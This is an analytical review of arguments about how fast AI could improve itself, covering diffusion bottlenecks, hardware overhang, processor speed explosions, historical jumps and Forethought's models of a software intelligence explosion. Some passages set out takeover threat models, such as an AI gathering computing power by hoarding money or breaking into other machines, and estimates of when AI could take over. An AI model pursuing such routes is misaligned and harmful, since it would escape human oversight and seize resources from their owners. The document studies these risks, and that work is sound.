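Hanson's complaint that intelligence isn't a single quantity leads to the claim that power will stay spread out. If a capable system needs thousands of good parts, one team can build only a few of them and has to get the rest from other people. Suppose a company makes 2% of the improvements it relies on, and AI makes its staff ten times as productive. The improvements it relies on then arrive only 18% faster. The company would have to make most of the parts itself before its own speed mattered much.

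One of Hanson's examples in the Foom debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*) was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart deliberately built computer tools to help his laboratory build better ones. The tools were impressive, but the laboratory never outgrew the rest of the computer industry, which adopted its ideas.

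Ramez Naam, a technology writer and former software engineer, made a similar point about the chip maker Intel in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel designed its chips on computers that ran on its own earlier chips, so every generation helped with the next, and software took over more and more of the engineers' work. Intel's growth still slowed. Vinding adds that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can grow explosively too.

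These examples are weaker than they look, because people did much of the work in every round of improvement at Intel and in Engelbart's laboratory. The argument for an explosion is about what happens when people no longer have to do that work. General models pose a difficulty for Hanson's view as well as Drexler's, because a single company can build one. But that company still buys its chips from others and trains its models on text that millions of other people wrote.

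### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Naam (2026) has since estimated, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In Yudkowsky's terms, that would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement worth 100 units would lead to another 10 to 20, those would lead to another 1 to 4, and the total would come to about 111 to 125. Progress would be a little faster than without the feedback, but people would have to keep paying for it.

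He expects this weakness to persist even if AI does all the research, because improving AI gets harder at every step. More training and longer thinking time both bring diminishing gains, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of what AI adds to research only makes up for the rising difficulty.

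Naam's most striking figures come from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, each doubling of tokens would yield about 7% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times the tokens. But the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality, and experiments also need computing power, which generated text can't replace. The figures are better evidence that token use is a poor measure of research than that AI contributes little to it.

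*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) responds to the objection that a company with enough chips could run millions of AI researchers at once. It argues that extra agents mostly make work faster, that they help much less with problems one agent can't solve, and that the gains on those problems may stop altogether. But one of its charts extends the measured gains to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and many people credited a large swarm of agents. A single success doesn't show how much the size of the swarm mattered, but it makes it less likely that the gains from adding agents stop early.

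Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but later evidence has weakened this part of the case. Two months later, the economist Noah Smith, whose blog published both essays, reviewed the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). He describes a November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Smith warns that the report relies on Anthropic's internal measure of ability and on data that outsiders can't see.

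According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration, but each unit of progress took more resources than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. Naam could therefore be right about diminishing returns even if he is wrong about the acceleration. He concedes that he may be wrong about more than the acceleration, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and the available data are poor.

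### From ability to use, and from use to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In a follow-up that year, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of organisations learning to use those products. Factories took about forty years after the first power stations to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. The delay may be longer where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals,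 partly because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics and so partly predicted what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, which they define as the capacity to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. To gain power, a very capable AI would similarly need access to money, machines or legal authority, and it would face people who had AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also doubt that AI could far outdo trained people at forecasting, since much of the future may be unpredictable for anyone.

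Programming is a good test of the first distinction because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who started using AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows how much activity rose with all three generations of tools together, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unattended.

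| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work, and at high values either can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight in the standard formula, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, and it measures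 quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

Much of the delay seems to come from code review, in which a second programmer checks a change before it goes into the product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

But a single company can get around this bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm put no limit on how much AI its developers could use, and it came close to the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice.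 The gains were largest in newer projects and barely visible in old ones.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and within months AI was checking more of them than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the firm later undid stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. Because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the size of its effect is uncertain.

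These results support the idea of a delay between ability and use, but ten months is much shorter than forty years. They also weaken the expectation that people will keep control by supervising. People here gave up much of the checking within a year, although no AI was seeking power, and they saw no fall in quality to warn them.

Clinical trials are a bottleneck that is much harder to get around. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, on 9 September 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A model that designed such a molecule in an afternoon would shorten almost none of that, because doctors would still have to wait to see how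 the patients responded. The wait limits how soon AI can improve health, but AI can still become more capable in the meantime.

### Whether skill needs practice in the world

The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe come after a system has become capable. The writer Tom Reed thinks AI can't become capable at most things until it is widely used. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But he argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would not produce a superintelligence that could cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

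Reed's first premise is that models become good at what they practise. Much of their recent progress has come from purpose-built practice tasks. Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model.

For most jobs, the material an AI would need to practise on doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, but it has few step-by-step records of real negotiations and their results. Reed compares training on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. More efficient learning wouldn't make up for missing material.

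An AI that practices in simulation also needs a way to tell whether it is improving. On SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI could therefore raise its scores without getting better at the real task. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed suspects that some information can't be simulated. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they have had the chance to buy it.

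But an AI might not need to know everything in advance if it could learn extremely quickly once it was out in the world. Reed replies that the automated researchers couldn't tell good learning methods from bad ones without varied, real problems to test them on. He compares an escaped "superintelligence" to himself playing a twelve-hour board game, when weeks of planning prove useless within about five minutes.

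This is a good argument against expecting every ability to jump at once, but the isolated data centre is a poor model of a real AI company. He and colleagues note that over 70% of developers reported using AI every day in 2026, so companies can already learn from a lot of real work, at least in programming. A system also wouldn't need every skill to be dangerous. It could do enormous damage if it were superhuman at programming and breaking into computers, even if it were mediocre at running a business.

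### Research inside one company

The main reply to all these writers is that AI research inside a company doesn't need wide adoption. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor the same day, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or app users. The ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' calculation is low because people are the scarce input, so it no longer applies if AI also takes over reviewing and deciding what to release.

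Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, takes this further in an essay that Smith quotes. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly went from worse than most people to better than the best, because answers are easy to check and models can practise thousands of times. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has argued for a year and a half that weak learning ability makes current models less productive. Reed even cites him as an ally on the need for wide deployment. If Patel is right about AI research and Reed about everything else, AI would improve very quickly at a narrow range of tasks while its other abilities lagged.

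Power could become concentrated even if progress is slow. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, yet he expects two or three companies to form an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. The diminishing returns Naam describes could also concentrate power, because if each step costs far more than the last, fewer companies can afford the next one. Reed hopes that the owners of real-world data will gain bargaining power, and gives Ukraine as an example, but he also thinks AI companies might take over whole industries to get the data.

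### What forecasters got wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that the general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

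| Prediction | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
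| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None by now | None |

Forecasters were most wrong about AI's abilities and right about the wider economy, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction fairly well. The revenue figure fits less well because it shows that people also adopted AI faster than expected, though $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output. Naam's argument is less secure than theirs, since the estimate of a weak loop depends on recent measurements continuing to hold.

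However, these forecasting errors aren't evidence of an explosion. Todd says his forecasts were low mainly because he gave too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024, and a fast trend can still be steady. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, at 70–90% of the scenario's pace by Todd's estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, raised their estimate from 65% to about 75% in July. At that rate, the scenario's first milestone would slip from March 2027 to late 2027.

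### What would count against the bottleneck view

Normal GDP growth wouldn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expects the economy to look normal until very late. AI proofs of more famous theorems wouldn't settle it either, because in mathematics, as in programming, AI can practise and check its answers entirely within the data centre.

Stronger evidence against this view would be a company whose AI improved faster and faster for a year or more while its computing power, staff and spending grew no faster than before. That would directly contradict Naam. If the company's lead over its rivals also grew with each new model, and a growing share of the world's chips didn't explain it, Hanson's expectation that nobody will outgrow the rest would look wrong. It would seriously weaken Reed's argument if a model did expert work at the first attempt in a field where its developer had neither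 customers nor practice data, such as negotiating large contracts.

Rivals and customers would notice a growing lead or an unexpectedly skilled negotiator. The first sign would be much harder to see from outside, because the company would hold the records of its own spending and progress. METR, for example, could assess Anthropic's acceleration only with data that Anthropic has not published.

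## Jumps from spare hardware, faster processors or a new idea

Even if AI speeds up its own research as little as Naam estimates, it could still jump ahead in other ways. A new method might run on computers that already exist in huge numbers, or AI systems might design faster and faster processors for themselves. A single new idea might also make every earlier method obsolete.

### Spare computing power

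Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it. When somebody found the method, far more computing power would be available than it needed, a surplus called a hardware overhang.

Suppose the method needs 1,000 chips for each copy of the AI, and the world has a million chips. If the inventor could use all of them, a thousand copies could run on the first day, or fewer copies that were larger or faster. A company with 50,000 chips could run only 50 copies. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions two ways an AI could get more computing power. It could save money and spend it all on a short burst of rented computing power, or it could break into other people's machines. The Slammer worm, a piece of malicious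 software, infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

Sandberg's blog post about the paper, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that an early breakthrough would be more gradual than a late one. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system will appear as soon as somebody can afford enough chips to run it. It will need nearly all of those chips, so at first the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the obstacle, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the method. If the computing power a project can afford doubles every two years, the project could run 32 copies after a ten-year search and about 1,000 after a twenty-year search. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that was both late and gradual.

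In 2010, software looked like the obstacle. Since 1970, computing power had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress seemed to depend on rare ideas and slow experiments, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

### Faster processors

A speed explosion begins when AI systems design the processors they run on. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, an AI that thinks at human speed designs a second generation of hardware. On that hardware it thinks faster than a person, so it designs the third generation in less time.

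Suppose people need two years to double the speed of processors, and AI takes over the whole job. If its first doubling also takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, because each doubling makes the AI itself run twice as fast. Ten doublings, which make processors about a thousand times as fast, take just under four years. Without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

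Chip manufacture changes this. If design takes one of the two years and manufacture the other, and only design speeds up, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. Ten of them take about 12 years. Processors still improve exponentially, but there is no explosion.

Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that a rapid speed explosion would require mostly automated manufacturing, though they think companies may have automated it by then. They also warn that partial automation could mislead people, who might see modest gains for years and then a sudden acceleration when AI took over the last few human tasks. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, handing over half at most doubles the speed, but handing over 99% makes the whole job up to 100 times as fast.

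Automation wouldn't remove every delay, though. Sandberg (2018) points out that materials and machines take time to respond, no matter how fast the computer controlling them is. New chip factories also take a long time to build. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, argue that a developer who needed many more factories would depend on companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The rest of the world would see how powerful AI had become, and the Netherlands might gain a say in what happened next.

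They therefore pay more attention to jumps that don't need a large increase in chip production. If AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts arrives before 2040, they think there is about a 60% chance that AI capable of taking over will come before AI has raised chip production to ten times its normal trend. They say they may well revise this figure.

Sotala adds in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that the routes can combine. Spare hardware could give the first AI chip designers a head start, and faster chips could then speed up research on software.

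### One missing idea

If intelligence depends on one simple principle, researchers might discover it in a single step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives some reasons to take this seriously, such as how quickly evolution seems to have produced human intelligence. But people have invented many simple things, and few caused sudden jumps. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it considered the question open.

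It also argues that easy copying can't cause a jump by itself. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of computers can run it the next day, but nearly all of them already have a player that is only slightly worse. The same could be true of the million chips in the earlier example. If a method half as good had appeared a year before, those chips would already be running it, and the new method would double the work AI could do instead of adding a thousand AI workers to a world that had none.

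This objection assumes that a weaker version of the idea is useful. Some ideas may provide no benefit until someone discovers the complete version, and then provide all of it at once. In that case the idea causes the jump, and the spare hardware makes it much larger.

In chess, researchers used up a large overhang gradually. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, plays as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Powerful enough hardware was therefore on sale three years before the match, and only the software was missing. Yet AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Programmers kept finding improvements and using them immediately.

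### An industry with few idle chips

Leading AI developers now buy chips as fast as they can and use them immediately, so few idle chips would be available to run a new method. This is much closer to Sandberg's case in which hardware is the obstacle.

A more efficient method can free up chips that are already in use. If it did the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, a company could run a hundred times as many AI workers on the chips it already had. It is unclear whether so large a saving could come in one step. Soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to four each year. At that rate, a hundredfold saving would be roughly three to four years of ordinary progress at once.

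Factories could also switch from making other chips to making AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, so switching the rest would have doubled its output of advanced AI chips fewer than three times.

A pause in software research could rebuild a hardware overhang. Greenblatt and Mallen estimate that hardware for language models grows about fourfold a year, counting both higher spending and better chips. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would resume with 16 times as much computing power. Christiano's proposal that developers stop improving their training algorithms for now has this drawback unless they also buy fewer chips.

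### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers extended each earlier trend and calculated how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

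They also judged whether each jump clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend, because noisy trends often produce records that look early.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Clearly outside the trend | Measures with at least one clear jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 | 42% |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 14 | 32% |

Ten events caused the 14 largest clear jumps. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength.

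The researchers chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the percentages are probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met the stricter standard, the rate would be 8%.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, sixteen years of improvement in aircraft affected the record all at once, and they crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners.

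The measured size of a jump also depends on which trend a researcher compares it with. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that trend applied to all ships, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some of Grace's findings support Christiano. Measures of product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Jumps were also rarer in measures of how well something did its main job. This fits the idea that people make steady progress on what they care about most, though Grace didn't test that directly.

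Each measure had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump. Both figures come from technologies that the researchers expected to have jumped.

A more serious limitation of the study as evidence about AI is that it leaves out jumps worth less than ten years of progress. That cutoff makes sense for bridges but not for a technology that improves several times over each year. At Greenblatt and Mallen's rate, four years of progress in algorithms would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 80 to 250, so a four-year jump could matter enormously and still not count. The study recorded no jump for AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, because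 it was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### Whether reasoning models caused a jump

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI used a test better suited to AI. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date.

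Three of Epoch's four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration: its own index of general ability, an index of mathematical ability, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch plotted the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so even a straight line meant exponential growth.

Across these three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Grace had similarly noticed that a jump often comes with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

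The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't trained their models much for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier scores, too few to detect a change reliably.

Greenblatt and Mallen cite OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, as a possible example of a large advance in algorithms. These models are probably the best recent example of a jump from a single new idea, though an imperfect one. In the same few months, developers also made heavier use of training by trial and error and gave models more computing power for each answer, so the advance may not have come from one idea alone. The faster progress was also mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch's test can't rule out that progress was still speeding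 up, because several steadily accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well.

### How a test score can jump

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no better scores. The November scores in the table come from Mowshowitz.

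| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score with OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at launch) | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Steady improvement can produce this kind of rise. Suppose a game requires 20 correct conclusions in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises in equal steps from 77% to 84%, 91% and 98%, the share of games it solves rises from 0.5% to 3%, 15% and 67%. The first step adds less than 3 percentage points to the score, while the last adds more than 50.

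ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something similar. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people to solve the games.

The way a model keeps track of a game also makes a large difference to its score. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% without the adapter and 98% with it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and nobody designed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

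None of this proves that the underlying progress was smooth. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and Epoch's analysis came out several months before the model. The March and May scores were too close to zero to show whether ability was rising steadily, so they gave almost no warning of the September result.

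## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

A single new idea improves AI only until developers have fully exploited it. If AI systems kept finding new ideas, progress might keep speeding up without any new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined that AI had taken over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed, so only software could improve. They count everything except the chips as software, including training methods, data and the tools that let a model act as an agent.

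### The loop and its threshold

In this loop, each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement. As in Bostrom's equation, progress speeds up only if this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the hardware runs one researcher, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

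Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The work still gets harder, but the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The general rule depends on the returns to software research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, S grows in proportion to E^r. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But each doubling also makes the workforce twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

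2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The two paper-writing examples have an r of about 0.6 and 1.7.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) | Infinitely many doublings |
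|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 4.5 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 10 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software, chips and spending together. Even if governments stopped all growth in hardware when AI took over research, AI might still advance about as much as it now does in a year, starting from systems that were already very capable.

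### Why progress would not become infinite

Nobody expects the last column of the table to come true, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much, however good the software is, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should be only slightly above the human level. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and people still gain from specialising and from working in larger groups. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show how long r would stay above 1.

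In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out another obstacle. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time never fell below a month, at most twelve rounds would fit into a year, and ability would stay finite no matter how much each round added.

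Growth could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving the generation time each round would be enough, as in a speed explosion. Rounds of 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

A round of improvement can already take only seconds when an AI agent redesigns its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. But the agent would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to use for a larger model. Ord agrees that this could work for a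 while but expects training time to reach a minimum.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Progress could level off because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, all of which might be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Such an explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, the world would still have to cope with ten years of progress every year.

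### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by looking at how much human effort past improvements took. If efficiency doubled every nine months while cumulative effort doubled every twelve, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's studies of several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
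| Linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving large logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

The image recognition figure has the best data. Efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. But the estimate's range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this figure doesn't rule out a fizzle. The number of researchers is also a rough measure of effort, since their average quality may have changed.

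Eth and Davidson made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures for modern AI. Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting, and doesn't fully capture new abilities. Each omission could double r, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, and the imagined AI researchers would not, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, which has a geometric midpoint of 1. They call a software explosion "at least decently likely" but say nobody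 can be confident either way.

### How quick and how big an explosion could be

Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, followed it with a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. In the simulation, computing power stays constant and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

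Forethought began with the image recognition estimate of r and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data, before adjustment | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
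| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The value of r depends heavily on these judgements. It would be about 4 with only the upward adjustments and about 0.4 with only the downward ones. Forethought therefore used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in the simulation, and estimates a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

The simulation also needs an estimate of how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers suggested about 10 times faster when they were asked for the total directly, and about 28 times when they were asked about separate sources of speed-up. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

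Nine hundred times as much labour speeds up progress so little because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the computers they use for experiments. In Forethought's middle case, doubling the labour makes progress only about 23% faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar concern about the usual model, in which people infer an explosion from historical growth rates.

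This difficulty leaves the threshold at 1 but makes the acceleration much weaker. Each doubling now takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. For an r of 2, that factor is 0.90 instead of 0.71. For Forethought's median of 1.2, it is 0.97 instead of 0.89. At that rate, software would have to double twenty times, a millionfold gain, before the pace of progress doubled. Forethought assumes that r declines steadily as software approaches its limits, so r would have fallen below 1 by then.

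Forethought ran the simulation many times with different inputs and counted how often several years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent rate, happened in a short period.

| Amount of progress | Chance of it within a year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3.

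The 60% figure depends less on the feedback loop than it seems to. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up is eightfold, which would bring four years of progress in a year even without further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average, so either the initial speed-up would have to be near the top of its range or r would have to stay well above 1 for some time.

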